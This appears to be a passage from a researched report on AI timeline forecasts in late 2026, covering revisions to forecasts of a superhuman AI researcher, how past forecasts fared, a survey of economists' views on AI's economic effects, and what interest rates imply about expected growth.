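METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, seemed to contradict that assumption. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from the assessment that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. That would put the speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup this large by November.

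All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50 percent. Lifland's forecast has changed more, since his August median for the automated coder, an easier milestone, was 2030. They also give top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, so they expect it to follow the superhuman researcher quickly.

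These are the dates that their methods give for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the research gain from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolate the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
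| Keep only the model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Research judgment, or "research taste", means knowing which experiments are worth running. It matters more as AI takes over the coding, because computing power for experiments is limited and a researcher with good judgment needs to run fewer of them.

The last method gives the earliest date and is probably the least reliable. The authors ran their model with many combinations of inputs and kept the runs in which AI's contribution reached 1.7 by November. Those runs were in the extreme tail of the model's results. If the model is wrong about how research speeds up, selecting those runs won't correct it. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. They call their analysis of where the model went wrong highly preliminary and say they published quickly because the matter was urgent.

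The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them draw on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own reports. METR said it would not be surprised if the pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3. If AI still accounted for 80 percent of the increase, its contribution would be a factor of 1.24, not 1.7. When a model gives a result a probability under 4 percent and an uncertain measurement then seems to show that result, there is reason to doubt both the measurement and the model. The November dates seem to reflect a judgment that the model was mostly at fault.

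### Who agreed and who held back

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks the revision goes in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he estimates the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, though without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thinks many people should have changed their minds months earlier, since METR mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying about themselves.

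Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, has one of the shortest timelines. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. By superintelligence he means AI much better than people at almost everything. According to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026), he cited as evidence METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

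His interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, had also changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's argument starts from mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years, mostly through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research hardly needs these abilities. Mathematicians want to understand things, but an AI company mainly wants to know which training recipe works better, and trying thousands of small variations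 may be enough to find out.

The comparison is imperfect because testing a training recipe takes far more computing power than checking a proof. Patel's forecast doesn't assume that today's models are nearly good enough for ordinary jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work. He expects automated research to supply the learning abilities that such systems lack.

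In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who used to work at Epoch AI, gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI software will improve itself explosively on a fixed stock of chips within three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast in November 2026 |
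|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything | about one third within a year |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
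| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | median 2040 |

Erdil's two rows show that comparing dates for different milestones can be misleading. His 2040 is 13 years later than the AI Futures Project's 2027, but the dates are for different milestones. On the question that both sides answered, Erdil says about 20 percent and Kokotajlo says more than 50 percent. They agreed in the interview that this isn't a huge difference.

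### What the disagreement is about

Sarma and colleagues sort disagreements about AGI into three questions: whether current approaches can reach it, how fast capability grows once AI contributes to research, and how fast the economy changes afterwards. They note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly on the second question. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, and they base this view on the third question, so an earlier date for the superhuman AI researcher gives them little reason to change it. The third question may matter most for post-scarcity.

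The first question is also still open, at least for work unlike AI research. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied how fast AI is taking over AI research. He adds that people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that is good at everything. They argue that this step needs data from other kinds of work, which takes time to collect.

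Kokotajlo replies that automated research would soon enable AI to learn from far less data. No one knows whether AI researchers could achieve this within months, using mostly simulations and existing data.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI has contributed as much to Anthropic's acceleration as METR thinks. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not for experiments. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be about 1.24 times as fast even without extra help from AI. A company whose researchers had become more productive would also have good reason to give them more computing power.

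A third argument concerns what researchers would give up to keep their AI. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to use current models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same reasoning, this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. But that is the speedup over GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so the total speedup from AI must be larger.

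### The case for decades

The strongest argument for timelines of several decades combines these doubts with a limit on spending. Spending on AI can't keep growing at its present rate for long after 2030 unless AI makes the economy much larger. If AI can't do most jobs by then, and automated research hasn't set off a self-sustaining acceleration, progress will depend on slower trends. If only hardware kept improving, effective compute would take about six times as long to double as it does now.

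This explains how a forecaster can have an early median and still take very late dates seriously. In August Brendan Halstead, the third author, had a median of January 2029 for the automated coder, but gave a 10 percent chance of it arriving after January 2050. Lifland gave the same chance to dates after October 2070. On this view, if AI doesn't reach the milestone soon, while spending is growing fast, it may take a very long time.

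Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that would be reasons to rethink the assumptions behind longer timelines: AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Neither has clearly happened. METR's latest time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, is about one working week. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, so the second sign could appear quite soon.

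Both signs concern computer work, and the case that automation will take decades is much stronger for jobs that depend on physical skill or on other people. Even for those jobs, a long timeline is compatible with fast progress in the near future. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Full automation by 2040 would require many more such skills.

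### How earlier forecasts did

Nobody can yet score forecasts of the big milestones, but the dates for many smaller forecasts have passed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with what different groups had expected. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

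Much of the evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Todd joined it in August 2025. He predicted faster progress on the two test scores below than most of the panel did:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
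| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

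Actual results exceeded every forecast in the table, by a huge margin for mathematics and programming tests and a modest one for use and revenue. The 5.7 percent figure is about four times Anthropic's estimate that AI was involved in 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026, so the choice of measure matters more here than the forecasting error.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI's AI did so in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he thought solving hard problems with known answers was much easier than having new ideas.

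Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. For example, a score that starts at 2 percent and doubles each year reaches 32 percent after four years, but someone who saw it rise from 2 to 4 and added two points a year would have expected 10 percent.

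Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70 to 90 percent of its pace, though most people thought its scenario too extreme. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, forecasting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

### What a record of underestimation is worth

Forecasters should probably move their dates earlier for some questions, but not necessarily for all. Anyone who still expects AI to improve on mathematics or programming tests at its 2023 pace has ignored a lot of evidence. Surveys whose respondents' forecasts of progress in mathematics were off by almost three decades deserve less weight on similar questions.

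But the record covers only 18 months, and its misses aren't independent. If a single change, such as the arrival of reasoning models, makes AI better at mathematics, programming and long tasks at once, every forecast that didn't account for the change will be too low. Five such misses may be little more informative than one. Sarma and colleagues regard the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

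The choice of questions also affects the forecasting record. People design new tests to be hard for current AI, so scores start near zero, and forecasts can underestimate progress by far more than they can overestimate it. Tests also need answers that are easy to check, which favours the kind of work AI learns fastest. Some well-known forecasts about messier work over longer periods overestimated progress, as when Hinton advised in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists.

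Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate over the same 18 months. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Predicting that post-scarcity will arrive sooner because forecasters underestimated AI's test scores would assume that they also underestimated its effect on the economy, and so far they haven't.

Even forecasters with excellent records do worse outside technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo published in 2021. That forecast correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024, but its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions mostly failed. *AI 2027* shows some of the same pattern. In its scenario, China merged its AI projects into one national effort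 by mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of that in August. Planning permission, taxes and the ownership of machines will affect when people can obtain cheap housing and care, and these forecasters have found such things hardest to predict.

Past revisions are also a poor guide to the direction of the next one. A forecaster who expects to bring a date forward again next quarter should do so now, far enough that a revision in either direction seems equally likely. The AI Futures Project pushed its dates back in 2025 and brought them forward three times in 2026, so its next revision could reasonably go either way.

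The coming year will test these forecasts better than any benchmark has so far. Suppose someone thinks two views are equally plausible, one in which a superhuman AI researcher has an 80 percent chance of arriving in 2027 and another in which the chance is 10 percent. If one arrives that year, the probability of the faster view rises from 50 to 89 percent. If none does, it falls to 18 percent. But the AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If the companies act on what their leaders proposed in September, a year without a superhuman AI researcher will be much weaker evidence of who was right.

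## What economists, forecasters and markets expect

When researchers asked economists how very capable AI would affect growth, jobs and wealth, the typical answers implied that post-scarcity would come long after 2050, even if AI progress was fast. Long-term interest rates have also shown little sign that investors expect explosive economic growth.

### A survey with three speeds of AI progress

The most detailed evidence on economists' views comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). It reports a survey, run between October 2025 and February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from think tanks and similar organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour. Most of the economists study AI, growth or technology.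 Only two of them came from the group reserved for Nobel laureates and other especially prominent economists.

Each person forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first on their own expectations and then on the assumption that each of three scenarios came true. The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people:

| Scenario | Software | Robots | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
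|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of freelance jobs that take a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Do the dishes as fast as people | 47% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | Outperforms every freelance engineer | Can help in any home or factory | 14% | 13% | 18% |

The percentages are each group's average probabilities. AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62 percent, almost the same as economists did.

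Karger and colleagues told participants that the scenarios covered only what AI can do, and that regulation or social norms might delay its use. In the rapid scenario, most of the technology needed for post-scarcity, including the robots, would therefore exist by 2030. Post-scarcity would still depend on adoption, construction and the distribution of income.

### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

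These are the median forecasts, with the figure for 2030 before the figure for 2050:

| Outcome | Recent value | Economists' own expectations | Economists, if rapid | AI experts, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5%, 2.5% | 3.3%, 3.5% | 3.7%, 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0%, 58.3% | 59.1%, 55.0% | 60.0%, 54.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2%, 75.0% | 75.0%, 80.0% | 75.0%, 80.0% |

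(Growth is the average for 2025–2029 and for 2045–2049.)

At the growth rates the economists forecast for the rapid scenario, the American economy would be about 2.3 times its present size by 2050 and would not grow tenfold until the 2090s. The scenario's growth and wealth concentration both have precedents. Karger and colleagues compare the growth rate to that of the decades after the Second World War. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, notes in its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, that the richest tenth last held 80 percent of American wealth in 1939.

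The forecasts for household income are even further from post-scarcity. Median American household income was $80,610 in 2023. Economists expect it to be $93,175 in 2050, after adjusting for inflation, or $100,000 if AI progress is rapid. Even in the rapid case, they expect the typical household's income to be only 24 percent higher than in 2023, twenty years after robots become able to help in any home.

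This is partly because economists expect workers' share of income to fall from 55 to 45 percent in the rapid scenario. But with an economy 2.3 times as large, workers' total income would still rise by more than 80 percent. Perhaps economists expect the best-paid workers to get most of the increase, or perhaps they kept each answer close to its historical trend without checking that the answers were consistent.

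Economists most often cited slow adoption as the reason for modest growth, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. Even in the rapid scenario, they expect generative AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. Superforecasters expect only 33 percent in 2050. Economists also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of chips and electricity. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none has.

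A few economists considered something like post-scarcity. Bayesian Investor's *FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) quotes one whose best case for 2050 was "material utopia for all". The economist entered this as growth of 20 percent a year, but admitted that such numbers become somewhat meaningless.

Economists' preferred policies also suit a world in which most people still have jobs. About 72 percent of economists supported retraining workers who lose their jobs to automation, while 37 percent supported a universal basic income of $1,000 a month and 14 percent supported a government job guarantee. Among the public, 48 percent supported the basic income and 57 percent supported the job guarantee.

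### Splitting up the disagreement

Karger and colleagues also examined whether people disagree more about how fast AI will progress or about how it will affect the economy. They measured disagreement in three steps, using variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

1. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts, once for the economist's own expectations and once for the rapid scenario. From these and the economist's probability of rapid progress, they worked out what the economist must expect otherwise. This treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario.
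2. They mixed all the distributions together, so that the result covers everything the economists consider possible. For growth up to 2030, the mixture has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points.
3. They divided the variance of the mixture into four parts.

| Source of variance in growth up to 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
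| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

The top two rows make up about 95 percent of the variance. If economists learned for certain whether AI progress would be rapid, only about 5 percent of it would disappear on average. Disagreement about the effects of AI is about 50 times as large as disagreement about its pace.

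The 0.3 percent is small because it depends on how much economists' probabilities of rapid progress differ, multiplied by the square of the extra growth that rapid progress would bring, and both are small. The published figures imply that rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth. A quarter of economists gave it a probability of 20 percent or more, and another quarter gave it less than 7 percent. The difference between 7 and 20 percent would therefore change an economist's growth forecast by only about 0.13 points. But when economists had to assume rapid progress, the middle half of their forecasts still ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, a difference of 1.6 points.

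The pattern is similar for 2050. Disagreement about effects accounts for 40 percent of the variance in economists' forecasts of how many people will be in the labour force, and for 62 percent in AI experts' forecasts. Disagreement about pace accounts for less than 1 percent in both groups.

These results suggest that the speed of AI progress is not the main unknown, at least for economists. But this is partly because economists expect rapid progress to add only one point to growth. If they expected it to add seven, and nothing else changed, disagreement about pace would matter as much as disagreement about effects. In Anthropic's model, growth just before 2030 is 13 points higher in the extreme scenario than in the modest one, although faster adoption causes much of that difference. For someone who expects effects that large, the speed of AI progress could still be the main unknown.

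### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham had come to the opposite conclusion in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), which compared more than a dozen published estimates of how much AI will add to growth. Karger and colleagues quote him as saying that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

The estimates he collected fit that description fairly well. Acemoglu's is the lowest, at 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, and assumes that firms will profitably automate 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years. Goldman Sachs estimates about 1.5 points, assuming that AI could replace up to a quarter of current work but no outdoor or physical labour. The double-digit estimates come from Korinek and Suh's scenarios for full automation and from Epoch AI's GATE model. In both, machines can eventually do every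 task.

Economics still explains some of the gap. Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs were both writing about the AI of 2023 and 2024, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 20, largely because they disagree about how much of that AI firms will find worth using. A high figure from a model also isn't always a forecast. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he doesn't predict average growth of 30 percent over the next ten years, although the model produces that figure with some reasonable inputs.

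The survey tests Cunningham's claim more directly because everyone in it assumes the same AI progress. If economists disagreed only about AI, those who assumed rapid progress should have forecast growth close to that in the automation models. Their median forecast was 3.5 percent growth in the late 2040s, compared with 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario. However, the rapid scenario stops short of full automation, since AI outperforms people at most tasks but not all. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the few tasks left to people can hold growth down for decades, so a low forecast for the rapid scenario isn't necessarily a mistake.

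But economists may not have fully imagined the scenario. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking himself what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. When he did ask, he concluded that things "would go bananas". If a specialist can go two years without asking this, many of the people who had eight hours for the whole survey may not have asked it either.

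Cunningham and the survey can both be right, because they compare different groups. The published estimates include a few from writers who expect machines to do everything and many from writers who consider only current AI. The survey's economists mostly agree that rapid progress is unlikely, so they disagree less about pace.

### What the survey could have missed

Some disagreement about AI may be counted as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people reading the same scenario could picture different AI, for example with better or worse robots. They think this had little effect, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in office work and slower progress in robotics.

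Treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario hides more disagreement, because economists differ a lot on how likely slow progress is. A quarter of them gave it less than a 17 percent chance, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. But they expect growth to be only 0.6 percentage points higher with moderate than with slow progress. Separating the two would probably raise the share of variance due to pace from 0.3 percent to between 1 and 2 percent, still far below 16 percent.

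The problem is more serious for 2050, because the scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not in the following twenty years. One economist might assume that progress stops in 2031 and another that AI can do every job by 2035, and the calculation would count this as a disagreement about economic effects. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who took part as a superforecaster, thinks participants' assumptions about those years differed considerably. The 2050 results therefore can't show that the pace of AI is unimportant over the period in which post-scarcity might arrive.

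The survey also asked about growth in two five-year periods, so its growth questions could miss a boom between them. Suppose growth is 2.5 percent in every year except 2035 to 2044, when it is 10 percent. The economy would be twice as large in 2050 as it would be without the boom, but the correct answer to both growth questions would still be 2.5 percent. One economist wrote that growth would slow again once industries had finished adopting AI. But most economists probably didn't have a large boom in mind, because it should have raised their forecasts of household income for 2050.

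Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently next to the questions. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* cites a 2023 survey by the same institute, on human extinction by 2100, to show how much the presentation of a question can matter. The median answer was 5 percent when people were asked for a percentage, but 750,000 times lower when they were asked for odds and shown examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Growth rates are more familiar than extinction risks, so the effect here was presumably much smaller.

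The calculation also counts any growth above 10 percent a year as 10 percent, so that a few extreme forecasts don't dominate the variance. But this removes the difference between 12 percent and 30 percent growth, which matters a great deal for when post-scarcity could arrive.

The sample of AI experts may be too cautious. Karger and colleagues drew up a list of about 2,200 people at AI companies, and only 30 completed the survey. Bayesian Investor wonders whether those who saw the least impact from AI were the most willing to take time off work for the survey.

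The blogger gave rapid progress a 49 percent chance, more than any other superforecaster, and forecast growth of 32 percent a year between 2030 and 2050. Over twenty years, that would make the economy about 260 times as large, compared with 1.6 times at 2.5 percent growth. The argument for such fast growth is that the speed of adoption depends on what AI can do. Existing firms may take decades to reorganise, but AI could start new firms, staff them mostly with AI and drive the old ones out of business. If so, it makes little sense to forecast capability and adoption separately more than ten years ahead. The argument seems strongest for software and business services, which face fewer physical and legal obstacles than construction.

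### Whether faster AI progress has changed economists' minds

People answered the survey before most of the acceleration of 2026. At least one part of the slow scenario already looks too pessimistic. In that scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day by the end of 2030. By November 2026, METR had found that the best models could complete about half of its software tasks that take a person a working week. METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance jobs, and the scenario also covers robots, so the slow scenario as a whole could still be the best match.

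Karger and colleagues compared their results with those of the expert panel LEAP, whose members answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. These are the medians for economists:

| Question | Main survey | LEAP, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of slow progress | 40% | 25% |
| Probability of rapid progress | 10% | 20% |
| Growth up to 2030, own expectations | 2.5% | 2.5% |
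| Growth up to 2030, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Growth in the late 2040s, own expectations | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Growth in the late 2040s, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 4.0% |

LEAP's economists thought rapid progress was twice as likely, but their growth forecasts for 2030 were no higher. This makes sense if rapid progress adds only one percentage point to growth, since raising its probability from 10 to 20 percent should raise the growth forecast by 0.1 points. Their forecasts for the late 2040s were half a point higher.

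The two groups were made up of different people, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in probabilities is a change of opinion. Both also answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's assessment of Anthropic. A new survey would probably find even higher probabilities of rapid progress. But if economists haven't changed their minds about its effects, being certain of rapid progress would raise their median growth forecast for 2030 only from 2.5 to about 3.3 percent.

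### What the public expects

In an August 2026 survey, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults five questions: which tasks AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much it will do by itself, how much more productive it will make people, and how long workers will need to find new jobs. Anthropic then used its model to calculate what these answers meant for the economy, rather than asking people to forecast GDP themselves.

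The typical person's answers imply that GDP will be 10 percent higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI, and that unemployment will rise to about 5 percent. The GDP gain is slightly larger than in Anthropic's substantial scenario. About one person in ten gave answers in line with the extreme scenario.

A 10 percent gain by the start of 2030 would require nearly 3 points of extra growth a year from mid-2026, bringing total growth to almost 5 percent a year. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, the median answer was 2.4 percent, or 3.5 percent if AI progress is rapid. The surveys were taken at different times and sampled different people, which may explain some of the difference. But the difference also suggests that many people expect a lot from AI and either don't expect it to change the economy much or haven't connected the two.

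The model's figure isn't necessarily the better forecast, because few people have a clear idea of what share of all work AI could do, and multiplying their answers together can compound the errors. If people overestimate reach, adoption and productivity gains by 30 percent each, the productivity effect comes out 2.2 times too large. Because the model leaves out robots and ends in 2030, the survey also provides little information about what the public expects for housing or personal care.

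### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Investors lose money when their expectations are wrong, so some economists trust market prices more than surveys. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) examines how these prices could be used to forecast the arrival of AI that transforms the economy. The most useful price is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation.

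Someone who expects to be ten times richer in twenty years has little reason to save now, and might prefer to borrow and spend some of the future income early. If most people think this way, many want to borrow and few want to lend, so interest rates rise. Fear of extinction has the same effect, because savings are worthless to people who don't live to spend them. In its simplest form, the standard theory says:

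r = ρ + γ × g + x

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and x is the yearly chance of extinction. γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1 and x is zero, growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, while growth of 15 percent gives 16 percent.

In the blog post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

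But interest rates say less about small probabilities. Suppose investors think that growth will either stay at 2 percent for 30 years or jump to 15 percent after the first ten. With the same impatience and γ as before, the real interest rate on a 30-year bond would be:

| Chance of the jump | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 9.0% |
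| 100% | 11.6% |

A 10 percent chance of explosive growth hardly affects interest rates, because investors value a bond mostly for the future in which they are poorer and need the money. If rates were 3 or 4 percent, investors could therefore still see a one-in-four chance of explosive growth, but they could not be confidently expecting it. Government borrowing and central banks also move interest rates, so a rise of a few tenths of a point would be hard to attribute to AI.

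Low interest rates also don't show whether investors doubt that AI will progress quickly or that it will have large effects. If rapid progress adds only one percentage point to growth, as the economists' answers imply, it should raise interest rates by only about one point, so an investor could expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still accept a low yield on bonds.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth that brings more of the same goods makes an extra dollar less valuable, as the theory assumes. But if AI led to new goods that people badly wanted, such as a treatment that added decades of healthy life, people might save to afford them, which would keep rates down. People who expected AI to destroy their wages would also have a reason to save. Under the theory, rates depend on how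 much richer savers themselves expect to be, so rates could stay low if most people expected the gains to go to someone else.

Markets may also be wrong. Someone who was sure of explosive growth could borrow for 30 years at a low fixed rate and expect to repay the loan easily. But the bet might take many years to pay off, and the profit would be worth little to an investor who by then was already rich or had died. Investors therefore have less reason to correct this error than most other market errors.

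Bond prices around the release of new AI models offer a more direct test. If a release convinced investors that explosive growth was closer, long-term interest rates should have risen. Around major releases in 2023 and 2024, long-term US rates instead fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard theory, this would mean that investors had come to expect less growth, or to think extreme outcomes such as extinction or post-scarcity less likely. Prices respond only to surprises, so investors may also have expected better models than they got. There were few releases to study, and other news affected bonds in the same weeks. The releases all came before the acceleration of 2026, so they can't show how investors have reacted to it.
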